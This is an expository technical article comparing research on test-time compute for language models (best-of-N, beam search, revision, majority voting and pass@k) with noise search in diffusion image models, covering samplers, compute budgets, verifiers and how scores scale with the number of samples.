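# Applying Language-Model Findings on Test-Time Compute to Noise Search in Image and Video Diffusion

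## What language-model sampling and diffusion noise search have in common

Test-time scaling means using extra computation when running a trained model, in the hope of a better output. It typically leaves no lasting change in the model, and *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this to distinguish it from test-time learning. The idea comes from large language models, where the simplest version is to draw many answers to the same maths problem and keep the one that looks most likely to be right. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) set out a framework for doing something similar with diffusion models, the dominant kind of image and video generator. A diffusion model starts from random noise, and some noises lead to better images than others, so noise search uses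 the extra computation to look for the better ones.

Studies of language models have found fairly regular patterns in how results improve with extra computation. Whether those patterns hold for images depends on how similar language and image models are, and the two build their outputs in quite different ways.

### How a language model samples an answer

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position the network takes in the prompt and everything written so far, and puts out a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The sampling program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the network again. This goes on until the network produces an end marker. Because every token is a random draw, the same prompt gives a different answer each time. (A setting called temperature controls how random the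 draws are. At temperature zero the program always takes the most probable token, and sampling again gains nothing.)

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways a search can use this variation. It can draw several answers and have a scoring model choose among them, or it can change the distribution they are drawn from, for instance by having the model revise its earlier attempts. The experiments used high-school competition maths. Because these answers are written in several steps, the search could use a process reward model, which scores each step of an unfinished answer and so lets the search drop a bad line of reasoning early.

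### How a diffusion model turns noise into an image

To train a diffusion model, developers mix clean images with random noise in varying proportions and train a network to undo the mixing. To generate an image, a sampler starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this as refinement from coarse to fine, with the rough structure appearing before the details. The sequence of partly denoised states between the initial noise and the finished image is called the sampling trajectory. Many recent image models are flow models, a closely related family that noise search applies to in much the same way.

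Write $x_t$ for the state at time $t$, with $t=1$ for pure noise and $t=0$ for the finished image, and $v$ for the network's output, which gives the direction of travel. The simplest deterministic sampler takes small steps along that direction:

$$x_{t-\Delta t} = x_t - v(x_t,t)\,\Delta t$$

This numerically solves an ordinary differential equation (ODE), so these methods are called ODE samplers. Nothing random happens after the first draw, so the initial noise determines the image for a given prompt and settings. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) uses this to make a paired comparison between a base model and fine-tuned versions of it, with each seed giving every model the same starting noise.

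A stochastic sampler solves a stochastic differential equation (SDE) and adds new noise at every step:

$$x_{t-\Delta t} = x_t - \Big(v(x_t,t) - \tfrac{1}{2}g_t^2\,\nabla\log p_t(x_t)\Big)\Delta t + g_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a fresh random array and $g_t$ sets how much of it is added. The gradient term moves the state towards more probable states, which compensates for the added noise and keeps the distribution of states at each time the same as it would be without that noise. Setting $g_t=0$ gives the deterministic sampler. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Flow Models via Stochastic Generation and Rollover Budget Forcing*, compute the gradient term from the direction $v$ that a flow model already outputs, so a user can switch samplers without retraining the model.

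The choice of sampler determines whether a search can branch partway through denoising. With an ODE sampler, two copies of a half-finished image end as the same image, so the search can vary only the initial noise. An SDE sampler can turn one half-finished image into several different final images. *Rethinking Test-Time Scaling for Generative Flow Matching Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that ODE samplers have become standard in large text-to-image models because they need fewer steps. In its experiments, an SDE sampler given three times as many steps as the ODE baseline still produced images that scored substantially lower. A user who wants branches from an ODE sampler can instead add noise back to a half-finished image and denoise it again, but this means repeating some of the steps.

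One more quantity comes almost free at every step. Following the current direction all the way to $t=0$ in a single jump gives the predicted clean image, which for a flow model that mixes image and noise linearly is

$$\hat{x}_0 = x_t - t\,v(x_t,t)$$

The denoiser estimates the average of all the clean images that could have produced the current noisy state. Early in denoising, very different images are still possible, so their average is blurred.

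### Budgets, verifiers and evaluators

Compute for noise search is usually measured by the number of function evaluations (NFE), the number of times the sampler runs the diffusion model. In their text-to-image experiments, Ma and colleagues used 30 steps per image, with one evaluation per step. Trying 64 initial noises therefore takes 64 × 30 = 1,920 NFE, the search budget in one of their main experiments.

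NFE can differ from the number of sampling steps, because some samplers evaluate the network more than once per step. Classifier-free guidance, a common technique for making images follow the prompt more closely, runs the network once with the prompt and once without it, which Lai and colleagues count as doubling the calls. If a model needs that second call, the 64 noises require 3,840 evaluations. Two searches with equal NFE can also take very different amounts of time, because NFE leaves out the model that scores the images. Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, timed several scorers and found that CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches a text, took 14 milliseconds per image, while a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model took 500. At those speeds, scoring 64 candidates takes about one second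 with CLIPScore and 32 seconds with the vision-language model. Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers*, attribute part of the overhead to converting between formats, since the generator works on a compressed array that the system must decode into pixels and then encode again for the scorer.

Guidance has a strength setting, the guidance scale $s$. The sampler combines the two network outputs as

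$$\tilde{f} = f(\text{no prompt}) + s\,\big[f(\text{prompt}) - f(\text{no prompt})\big]$$

so that $s=1$ means no guidance and larger values push the image further towards the prompt. Larger values also make images for the same prompt more alike. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports falling diversity on Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the scale goes from 3.5 to 7.5. One might then expect a low scale to suit a search, which needs variety to choose from. Bhatnagar tried scales of 1, 2.5, 4.5 and 7 with 16 candidates per prompt, and 7 came out best, though 4.5 did almost as well. The best setting evidently has to come from a trial.

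A verifier is the model that chooses among candidates during the search. For images, it takes a picture and usually the prompt, and returns a score. An evaluator judges the chosen output afterwards, and may be another model, a metric or a person. Bhatnagar calls the two "picker" and "judge". Keeping them separate matters because a search finds whatever the verifier scores highly, including images it overrates. If the same model also evaluates the output, those errors count as successes.

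The simplest search is best-of-N: draw N independent candidates and keep the one with the highest verifier score. Diffusion papers often call it random search. Its ceiling is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent samples is correct. If a model gets a prompt right with probability $p$ in a single draw, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model gets a prompt right one time in ten, the probability that at least one of 16 samples is correct is $1-0.9^{16}$, or about 81%. A perfect verifier, with access to the evaluator's verdict, would always pick a correct sample when there was one, so best-of-16 would also succeed about 81% of the time. A verifier that chose at random would succeed 10% of the time. Real verifiers usually fall between these two rates, and a perfect one can't be deployed because it would need the evaluator's verdict in advance.

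In the diffusion and language-model studies, a prompt's difficulty means how rarely a particular model succeeds in a single draw, so the same prompt can be hard for one model and easy for another. Snell and colleagues drew 2,048 answers per question and sorted the questions by success rate into five equal groups. These groups predicted the value of extra computation better than human-assigned difficulty labels did. Bhatnagar calls a prompt hard when either the base model or its fine-tuned version passes on at most 4 of 32 images, which covers 156 of 398 test prompts. Both procedures need many samples and a way to check them, so they suit research better than a live service.

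### The correspondence and its weak points

With these terms in place, most methods for searching over a language model's answers have a recognisable counterpart in noise search.

| Language model | Diffusion model | What the pair shares |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled answer | One initial noise and the image it leads to | An independent draw that costs a full run |
| Reasoning step | Denoising step | A point at which a search can score a candidate and drop it |
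| Process reward model | Verifier score of the predicted clean image | A judgement of unfinished work |
| Revision of an earlier answer | Search near a good noise | New candidates that start from an old one |

The parallel is strongest in the top row of the table. Best-of-N needs only independent samples and a score for each, and pass@k is calculated the same way for proofs and images. The parallel weakens further down the table.

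Maths answers are right or wrong, whereas image quality is mostly a matter of degree. Snell and colleagues define the best use of a budget as the one that maximises the chance of matching the known correct answer. No such answer exists for "a papaya fruit dressed as a sailor", a prompt that Yu and colleagues used. For open-ended prompts like this, Ma and colleagues had a language model grade each image from 0 to 100 on five aspects, including originality and emotional resonance. Pass@k is undefined on such a scale until someone picks a threshold. Images can be graded as right or wrong on benchmarks like GenEval, whose prompts ask for things that can be checked, such as three objects or a cup to the left of a plate. The closest comparisons with language models therefore come from these prompts. Even there, grading is less reliable than in maths, and Bhatnagar counted an image as correct only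 if two automatic evaluators agreed. When several solutions sampled from a language model reach the same final answer, a search can also add up their scores. This has no obvious equivalent for images, because two images generated from the same prompt have no final answer in common.

Unfinished outputs are much easier to judge in text than in images. The words in a partial answer are complete and will not change, so a verifier can score them as they stand. For a partly denoised image, the verifier has to score a prediction of the clean image, which lacks fine detail. Yu and colleagues found that verifiers trained on finished images misrank these predictions, favouring simple, cartoonish pictures with strong edges over ones that would have become more detailed. This is partly because ordinary image verifiers are not trained to predict how unfinished images will turn out, whereas Snell and colleagues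 trained their process reward model to estimate, from a given step, how likely the answer was to be correct. Waiting for more denoising steps gives the verifier a clearer image but uses more compute per candidate.

Text prefixes are also easy to reuse. A search can keep the first half of a promising answer and sample many different second halves without recomputing the first. Riise and colleagues argue that this is the main reason search does more for models built on discrete tokens. They tested an image model that generates discrete tokens at 13 successive scales. By reusing shared beginnings, they scored 195 images with 1,365 function evaluations, where independent sampling would have needed 2,535. A diffusion model with an SDE sampler can also share the early part of a trajectory among several branches, but the ODE samplers in common use cannot. Since the model Riise and colleagues tested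 generates images, the difference depends more on the method of generation than on whether the output is text or images. Some language models also use diffusion, filling in masked tokens in no fixed order, and *Prism* (2026) notes that ordinary process reward models can be unreliable on half-masked text.

Adding steps also has a different effect in the two kinds of model. When a language model writes more reasoning, each step can add a new idea. In an image model, the user sets the number of denoising steps. With an ODE sampler, 60 steps from a given noise follow the same underlying path as 30, only more accurately, so the extra steps mostly bring the result closer to an image that was already determined. It is therefore reasonable to compare denoising steps to reasoning steps when describing where a search can intervene, but the comparison is misleading about what more steps achieve.

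Revision is probably the loosest match in the table. Snell and colleagues' revision model was given up to four earlier attempts and had been trained on examples in which wrong attempts precede a correct one. The nearest counterpart in Ma and colleagues' work is zero-order search, which starts from a pivot noise, draws candidates at a fixed distance from it, generates and scores an image from each, and moves the pivot to the best candidate. Each round passes on only the highest-scoring noise, so the search has no information about what was wrong with an image, such as a cup on the wrong side of a plate.

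Snell and colleagues asked how to use a fixed compute budget on a given prompt to get the best expected result from a language model, and they call the answer the compute-optimal strategy. Someone with 1,920 NFE per image prompt faces the same choice. They could try 64 fresh noises, refine a few noises over several rounds, or start a larger number of candidates and abandon most of them early. Some of the budget might be more useful on a harder prompt or in a bigger model. Language-model results that rest only on drawing samples and choosing among them can reasonably be expected to carry over to diffusion, but those that depend on readable partial answers or on learning from a previous mistake need testing on diffusion models first.

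## What the language-model studies found

Much of the research on test-time compute builds on experiments that Snell and colleagues published in August 2024. Some earlier studies had reported gains from using more test-time compute, while others found that the same kinds of technique did little for complex tasks such as maths. Snell and colleagues found that a technique's effect depends heavily on how hard the question is for the model, so a technique that helps on one question can be useless or harmful on another.

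### Matching the strategy to the question

The experiments used Google's PaLM 2-S* model and MATH, a maths benchmark with 12,000 training questions and 500 test questions. Snell and colleagues chose maths because they expected extra computation to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs and the hard part is reasoning from it. PaLM 2-S* could solve some of the problems but had much room to improve.

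In symbols, the compute-optimal strategy for a question $q$ and a budget $N$ is

$$\theta^*_q(N)=\arg\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \text{Target}(\theta,N,q)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y=y^*(q)\}\big]$$

$\theta$ stands for the settings a user can change, such as the width of a search or the number of revisions. Each choice of settings produces a distribution of final answers, written $\text{Target}(\theta,N,q)$. The term in square brackets is 1 when the answer $y$ matches the correct answer $y^*(q)$ and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability of a correct answer.

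The formula requires the correct answer, so nobody can apply it directly to a new question. Snell and colleagues instead chose settings according to a question's difficulty. They grouped questions by success rate over 2,048 attempts into five bins of about 100 each, and looked for the best settings for each bin. They chose the settings on one half of a bin, measured them on the other half, and then swapped the halves, so that no question was scored with settings it had helped to choose. They also tried a version that doesn't need correct answers, in which they sorted the questions by a verifier's average score for the same 2,048 attempts.

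Both versions require a lot of sampling. Estimating a question's difficulty took eight times as many samples as the largest search, which used 256 answers per question. Snell and colleagues acknowledged this extra computation but left it out of their comparisons. They suggest that a practical system could reuse some of it for the search itself. Until someone can estimate difficulty with little extra compute, their efficiency figures are best read as what a system could gain if it already knew how hard each question was.

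### Three ways to search with a verifier

For the search experiments, Snell and colleagues first trained a process reward model on a public dataset of human labels, but even best-of-N easily exploited its mistakes. They suspected this was because GPT-4 had written the dataset's solutions, which differed from PaLM 2's. They then trained another process reward model on PaLM 2's own solutions, rating each step by how often PaLM 2 reached a correct answer when continuing from it.

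They used this verifier for best-of-N and for two kinds of search that also act on unfinished answers:

- Beam search makes choices along the way. With N = 16 and a beam width of 4, the model writes 16 possible first steps and the search keeps the 4 that the verifier scores highest. The model then writes 4 possible next steps for each survivor, which makes 16 again. This continues until the answers are complete or the search has gone through 40 rounds.
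- Lookahead search works like beam search but previews what comes next. For each candidate step, the model writes up to $k$ further steps at temperature zero, and the search ranks the candidate by the verifier's score at the end of the preview. Because previews cost computation, Snell and colleagues counted N beams as N × ($k$ + 1) answers. With $k$ = 3, a budget of 64 answers pays for only 16 beams.

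All three finish by adding up the verifier's scores for all solutions that reach the same final answer and returning the answer with the highest total.

At small budgets, beam search did much better than best-of-N. Its lead shrank as the budget grew towards 256 answers, and it often ended up behind. Lookahead search generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget, even though it had more information about each step, probably in part because its previews used up some of that budget. Snell and colleagues also blame over-optimisation, since a more powerful search is better at finding answers that the verifier scores too highly. Some of the solutions found by search ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long.

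The averages hid large differences between easy and hard questions. In the two easiest bins, beam search became less accurate as its budget increased, while best-of-N did not. In bins 3 and 4, beam search consistently beat best-of-N. In bin 5, the hardest, no method made much progress. Snell and colleagues suggest that on easy questions the verifier is mostly right already, so searching harder mainly amplifies its remaining errors, whereas on harder questions the model seldom finds a correct answer by itself, and guidance at each step can make one more likely. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately.

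Snell and colleagues picked the better method for each difficulty bin and, with only 16 generated answers, nearly matched best-of-N with 64. This fourfold reduction is the most favourable case. At higher compute budgets, some of the benefit disappeared when they used the verifier's estimate of difficulty instead of the true success rate.

### Revising an answer or starting again

In the other set of experiments, the model was given its earlier attempts and tried to improve on them. Prompting existing models to correct their own mistakes was largely ineffective for this kind of problem, so Snell and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S* to do it. To build the training examples, they sampled 64 answers per question and favoured wrong answers whose text was close to the correct one, so that the model would learn to repair a mistake instead of starting afresh.

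The model's success rate rose gradually as it made more revisions, even beyond the four earlier attempts in its training examples, but it also turned about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones. The earlier attempts in its training examples were all wrong, so it had not been trained to leave a correct answer alone. Snell and colleagues therefore kept every answer in the chain and chose among them at the end, with either a verifier or a majority vote. With this selection step, a chain of N revisions did slightly better than N independent attempts by the same model.

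A budget can also be split between the two. With 128 answers to spend, a system could make one chain of 128 revisions, 128 separate attempts, or something in between, such as 8 chains of 16. Easy questions did best when the whole budget went on revision, while harder ones did best with a mixture. One interpretation is that revision works like a local search, polishing an answer that is already roughly right, whereas fresh attempts can try entirely different approaches. Choosing the mixture according to difficulty beat best-of-N with up to four times less computation, for example with 64 answers instead of 256. (Snell and colleagues also found that a small model with extra computation could sometimes beat one about 14 times larger, mostly on easier questions.)

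### What repeated sampling can reach

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest strategy at a much larger scale, drawing up to 10,000 independent answers per problem. They measured coverage, which is pass@k averaged over the problems. Their five tasks included maths word problems, formal proofs, programming contests and software issues from GitHub.

Coverage kept rising over several orders of magnitude. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of the programming-contest problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On the GitHub issues, 250 attempts raised the share that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved from 15.9% to 56%, well above the 43% that was then the best result for a single attempt. For most models and tasks, Brown and colleagues could describe the relationship between coverage $c$ and the number of samples $k$ with the formula

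$$c \approx \exp(a k^b)$$

where they fitted $a$ and $b$ to the data. Over much of its range this curve is close to a straight line when the horizontal axis is logarithmic. In other words, each tenfold increase in samples adds a similar amount of coverage, so each individual sample adds less and less. Some curves fitted poorly, and there were cases where sampling gained nothing at all. The Pythia models, which had probably seen less code in training, solved none of the programming-contest problems in 10,000 attempts.

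High coverage is only useful if something can pick out the correct answer. A proof checker can do this for formal proofs, and a test suite can for code, though imperfectly. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the GitHub issues had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same solution. Maths word problems have no such checker, so the researchers tried majority voting, a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores.

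All three selection methods stopped improving at around 100 samples. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the accuracy of the selection method that improved most rose from 40.50% to 41.41%, so it still returned a wrong answer to more than half the problems.

The correct answers may still have been recognisable. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions to easier word problems that had reached the right answer, and the reasoning was also correct in over 90% of them. A better verifier could therefore have used the reasoning to help identify correct answers. But the experiment shows that coverage can be a misleading forecast of what a user will get.

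### Why voting stops improving

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) proved in *Inference Scaling Laws* that the accuracy of majority voting approaches a limit as the number of samples grows, because the vote settles on whichever answer the model is most likely to give. If that answer is wrong, more samples can't help. Suppose a model answers 12 in 40% of its attempts and gives the correct answer, 15, in 30%. A vote among a few samples will sometimes return 15 by luck, but a vote among thousands will almost always return 12. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, instead rises with more samples and reaches 97% after ten attempts.

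Their proof also shows that accuracy approaches the ceiling exponentially fast, which fits the early plateaus that Brown and colleagues saw. Weighting the votes with a reward model raises the ceiling if the reward model gives higher scores to correct answers on average, but the new ceiling still depends on fixed properties of the language model and the reward model. The theorem doesn't apply directly to images because they have no shared final answer to vote on. More generally, though, a selection method can stop improving results long before sampling stops producing good candidates.

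Wu and colleagues looked for the combination of model size, amount of generated text and search strategy that gave the lowest error rate for a fixed number of floating-point operations (FLOPs). Small models that sampled many times often did best at low budgets, and larger models overtook them once the small ones had stopped improving.

The study's new search method, called REBASE, spreads its budget more evenly than beam search does. At each step, a reward model gives every partial solution $j$ a score $R_j$, and the number of continuations that the solution receives is

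$$W_j=\text{Round}\left(B\,\frac{e^{R_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{R_k/T}}\right)$$

where $B$ is the number of continuations available and $T$ controls how strongly the search favours high scores. With 16 continuations, four partial solutions scoring 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and $T$ = 0.2, they would receive 10, 4, 1 and 1. A search that kept only the top scorer would give it all 16, and would have no way back if the reward model was wrong.

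In Wu and colleagues' tests on MATH, REBASE with 32 solutions reached 46.8% accuracy using Llemma-7B, a model specialised for maths. Ordinary sampling with 256 solutions reached 45.5% and used almost seven times as many FLOPs. The advantage came mainly from harder problems, and the two methods were about equal on easy ones. This supports Snell and colleagues' finding that guided search is more useful on harder questions. REBASE stayed ahead of sampling at every budget tested, whereas Snell and colleagues saw beam search decline at larger budgets. That decline therefore doesn't seem to be a property of all guided search, and it may come from discarding too many candidates based on an imperfect score. Monte Carlo tree search, a more elaborate method that simulates many continuations to evaluate each step, did worse than plain sampling, much as lookahead search had.

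### Tests on other models and verifiers

Snell and colleagues drew their conclusions from one base model and one benchmark. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with several process reward models and with models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It compared best-of-N, beam search and a variant of beam search that splits the budget among independent subtrees to keep the candidates more diverse.

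The best method changed with the size of the model. Below 7 billion parameters, best-of-N did better on easy problems and beam search did better on harder ones, as Snell and colleagues had found. Between 7 and 32 billion, the diverse variant of beam search did well on easy and medium problems, and standard beam search did well on hard ones. At 72 billion, best-of-N was best at every difficulty. Liu and colleagues think this is because large models reason well enough not to need a verifier's help at each step.

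The evidence on what the largest models need for hard problems calls for some caution because it comes from a small group of problems. Qwen2.5-72B solved 76.2% of the 500 problems more than 80% of the time, so it did worse on at most 119. Liu and colleagues also used this result to criticise the five equal bins, since the "hard" fifth for a strong model may contain problems it usually solves. They used fixed thresholds instead, and called a problem hard only if the model solved it less than 10% of the time.

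The choice of verifier mattered just as much. Snell and colleagues had trained theirs on the same model that wrote the answers, which takes a lot of compute to repeat for every new model. Liu and colleagues used ready-made verifiers, most of them trained on other models' solutions. Beam search scaled well with some of these, but with others it did worse than a majority vote and best-of-N was usually the better choice. One verifier gave high scores to short responses and led the search to wrong answers, a problem similar to the one- and two-step solutions that Snell and colleagues had seen. A verifier that scores every step has many more chances to misdirect a search than one that only compares finished answers.

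In later work on revision, *SETS* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) had newer models check and correct their own answers without extra training. The method samples several answers, lets the model revise each one until it judges the answer correct or reaches a set limit on rounds, and then takes a majority vote. Across benchmarks in planning, reasoning, maths and coding, it improved accuracy by up to 10.9% over alternatives such as repeated sampling or revising a single answer. The need for a specially trained revision model therefore seems to have been a limitation of older models, while combining fresh attempts with revision still helped.

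### Predicting the gain from a few samples

The 2,048 samples per question in the original study raise the question of whether a system can predict the value of further search more cheaply. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, do this by looking at the best scores in a small sample. The result of best-of-N depends mostly on the upper tail of the score distribution, meaning the few answers that score far above average. In their data this tail closely followed a normal distribution, even when the rest of the scores did not. They estimate the mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ of the normal curve that fits the tail, and predict the expected best score from N samples as

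$$\hat V_N=\hat\mu+\hat\sigma\,E(N)$$

where $E(N)$ is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. This maximum is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Going from 10 to 100 samples therefore improves the expected best score by 0.97 $\sigma$, and going from 100 to 1,000 improves it by only 0.73 $\sigma$. A question with a large $\sigma$ gains more from extra samples than one with a small $\sigma$, so a system could take a few samples of every question first and then spend most of its budget where the predicted gain is highest.

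Li and colleagues use the same idea to search. Their algorithm writes several possible beginnings, completes each one a few times, and spends the rest of the budget on the beginning that it predicts will lead to the highest-scoring answer. It achieved higher scores than best-of-N with the same budget. But the method predicts a reward model's scores, not whether an answer is right. If the reward model overrates the highest-scoring answers, extra samples can make the final answer worse even when the prediction is accurate.

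### When time is the budget

Counts of generated answers or tokens also don't measure how long the user waits. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared one long chain of reasoning with a majority vote among many shorter ones. To reach the same accuracy on MATH problems, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model needed about nine times fewer tokens with the single chain but finished 1.6 times faster with the vote.

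A processor generating a single answer spends most of its time loading the model's parameters from memory, once for every token. If it generates 16 answers in parallel, they share each load. Wang and colleagues found that going from 1 to 16 parallel answers raised accuracy by nearly 10% with almost no extra delay. At 64 answers, the further gain was slight and the delay began to grow. These results apply to a system serving few requests at once, since a busy server may have no spare capacity.

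Adding processors doesn't necessarily make a model much faster. In a preliminary study, *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?*, Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2025) split a 14-billion-parameter model across four processors and made it only 1.7 times faster on average. A 1.5-billion-parameter model became slower. They also found that accuracy leveled off as reasoning time increased.

Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, argue that a single number describes a budget poorly. They distinguish extending one answer, sampling many complete answers, and searching over partial ones, because these differ in the resources they use and how they fail. They also recommend reporting the resources used for verification separately from those used for generation. All of this applies to noise search. A system with enough capacity can denoise 64 independent noises in parallel, but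 a search that refines a good noise over several rounds has to finish each round before starting the next.

### Models that reason at length

Since late 2024, developers have increasingly trained models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. This moves part of the search into a single response and has made it harder to predict how accuracy changes with computation.

Some of the apparent gains come from how researchers run the experiments. One popular technique controls the length of reasoning by cutting it off at a maximum or adding the word "Wait" when the model would otherwise stop. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) points out that cutting reasoning short can easily produce a curve that shows accuracy rising with computation. A more useful test is whether extra computation improves on the model's accuracy when its reasoning length isn't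 controlled. An image study could have the same problem if its graph began at an unusually low number of denoising steps.

Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. *R-Horizon* (2025) reports substantial declines on tasks that combine several problems, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that more computation can hurt on questions that depend on factual knowledge. The second result fits Snell and colleagues' reason for choosing maths, since reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that models differ in how long they can reason coherently. Some benefit from longer reasoning on hard problems, while others do better with short reasoning whatever the difficulty, and the paper suggests that this depends largely on how a model was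 trained.

These results limit how far we can generalize the rule that harder questions should get more computation. They apply less to best-of-N, where attempts are independent, so a bad one can't make the next one worse. An image model with fixed weights doesn't write a chain of reasoning as it turns noise into an image, so the findings most worth testing on it are those about sampling, search and selection.

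### Findings to test on diffusion models

1. Returns diminish. Each additional sample adds less than the one before, and accuracy with a real verifier levels off well before coverage does.
2. The best search method depends on the budget. Methods that discard candidates early do well when the budget is small, and can fall behind best-of-N when it is large.
3. The best search method also depends on difficulty. Independent sampling or revision of a first attempt is enough for easy prompts, while harder ones gain more from guided search or a mixture of methods.
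4. The hardest prompts gain little. If the model almost never succeeds in a single draw, no affordable amount of search helps much.
5. Strong search leads to over-optimisation. Beyond some point, the verifier's score keeps rising while the quality of the output stalls or falls.

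## How gains grow with more steps and more noises

A user can give an image model more computation by raising the number of denoising steps, which a language model doesn't have, or by keeping the steps fixed and trying more initial noises. The language-model studies suggest that extra candidates will help at a diminishing rate, but they don't cover denoising steps, so choosing between the two options requires evidence from image models.

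### More steps stop helping early

Ma and colleagues first compared the two options on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, where the model receives a class label such as "volcano" instead of a written prompt. Their main model, SiT-XL, generates 256 × 256 pixel images. They used a deterministic sampler, so only the initial noise could vary. Generating the final image took 250 function evaluations, and they used any beyond that for search. They evaluated 50,000 images at a time with two standard metrics. FID measures how far the statistics of the generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. The Inception Score is higher when a classifier labels the images with high confidence and they cover many classes.

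Extra steps improved the images at first, but the gains flattened after a few dozen. Ma and colleagues attribute this to two errors that build up during sampling: the network's estimates are slightly wrong, and each finite step departs a little from the true path. Taking more, smaller steps reduces only the second error.

*SANA 1.5* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same limit in a text-to-image model developed at NVIDIA. The model's images looked good after 20 steps, and using 50 made no significant visible difference. An object misplaced early in denoising stayed in the wrong place because later steps mostly add detail.

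Trying more noises worked much better. Ma and colleagues first used a perfect verifier, which chose images by the same metric later used to evaluate them. Both metrics, Inception Score and FID, improved substantially at every guidance strength they tried, so better noises existed and a search could find them. They then switched to verifiers that a user could actually have, such as an ordinary image classifier. Inception Score kept rising with more candidates, but FID got worse beyond a certain number. FID depends partly on how varied the images are, and always picking the image that a classifier scores as most typical of its class reduces that variety.

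The text-to-image experiments used FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter model, and DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts in 11 categories. Three scoring models together picked one image per prompt, and a language model graded that image out of 100.

| Images tried per prompt | Overall grade | Accuracy to prompt | Originality | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.29 | 89.35 | 67.58 | 93.00 |
| 4 | 85.17 | 91.33 | 68.49 | 93.42 |
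| 16 | 86.42 | 91.95 | 71.52 | 93.76 |
| 64 | 88.08 | 93.83 | 75.38 | 93.57 |

Most of the improvement came from accuracy, originality and emotional resonance, which rose from 73.99 to 79.34. Visual quality barely changed, and internal consistency ended where it started, at 97.04. Those two grades had little room to rise, but one would also expect this pattern if a new noise changes what is in the picture more than how well it is rendered.

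Each fourfold increase in images raised the overall grade by more than the one before, first by 0.88, then by 1.25, then by 1.66. The gain per extra image still fell steeply, from about 0.3 points for each of the first three to about 0.03 for each of the last 48. A separate run with 96 images scored 88.18, only 0.10 more than the run with 64. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because only one image was graded for each of 200 prompts.

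### How the best score grows

A little probability theory gives a clearer idea of what to expect. Many verifiers give each image a graded score. For one prompt, let $F(s)$ be the probability that a single image scores at most $s$. The best of $N$ independent images scores at most $s$ only if all of them do, so

$$P(\text{best}\le s)=F(s)^N$$

If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best score is

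$$\mu+\sigma\,E(N),\qquad E(N)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,N\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. This is the same $E(N)$ that Li and colleagues used to predict the value of further samples from a language model. It is about 1.0 for 4 images, 1.8 for 16, 2.3 for 64 and 2.8 for 256. The first four images therefore gain a whole standard deviation over a single draw, while going from 64 to 256 gains only half of one, at a cost of 192 more images.

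The growth is slow because very good images are rare. The best score among $N$ images is usually close to the score that only one image in $N$ exceeds. In a normal distribution, the share of images more than $z$ standard deviations above the mean falls roughly like $e^{-z^2/2}$. Setting this equal to $1/N$ gives $z\approx\sqrt{2\ln N}$, which is somewhat too high at these values of $N$ but has the right shape. If the share fell like $e^{-z}$ under a different distribution, the best score would grow with $\ln N$, which is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. If the score had a maximum that many images came close to, the curve would level off near that maximum.

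As with language models, the gain is also proportional to $\sigma$, so searching doesn't help if every noise leads to an equally good image.

Riise and colleagues measured this kind of curve for Infinity-2B, their token-based image model. It isn't a diffusion model, but best-of-N works on it in the same way. They generated 500 images for each of the 200 DrawBench prompts and scored them with CLIPScore, with ImageReward, which predicts human preferences, and with an aesthetic score from 0 to 10. For each budget $k$, they picked $k$ of the 500 images at random, recorded the highest score, and repeated this 10 times. (When $k$ is close to 500, the 10 repeats use nearly the same images, so the far end of the curve is less certain than the rest.)

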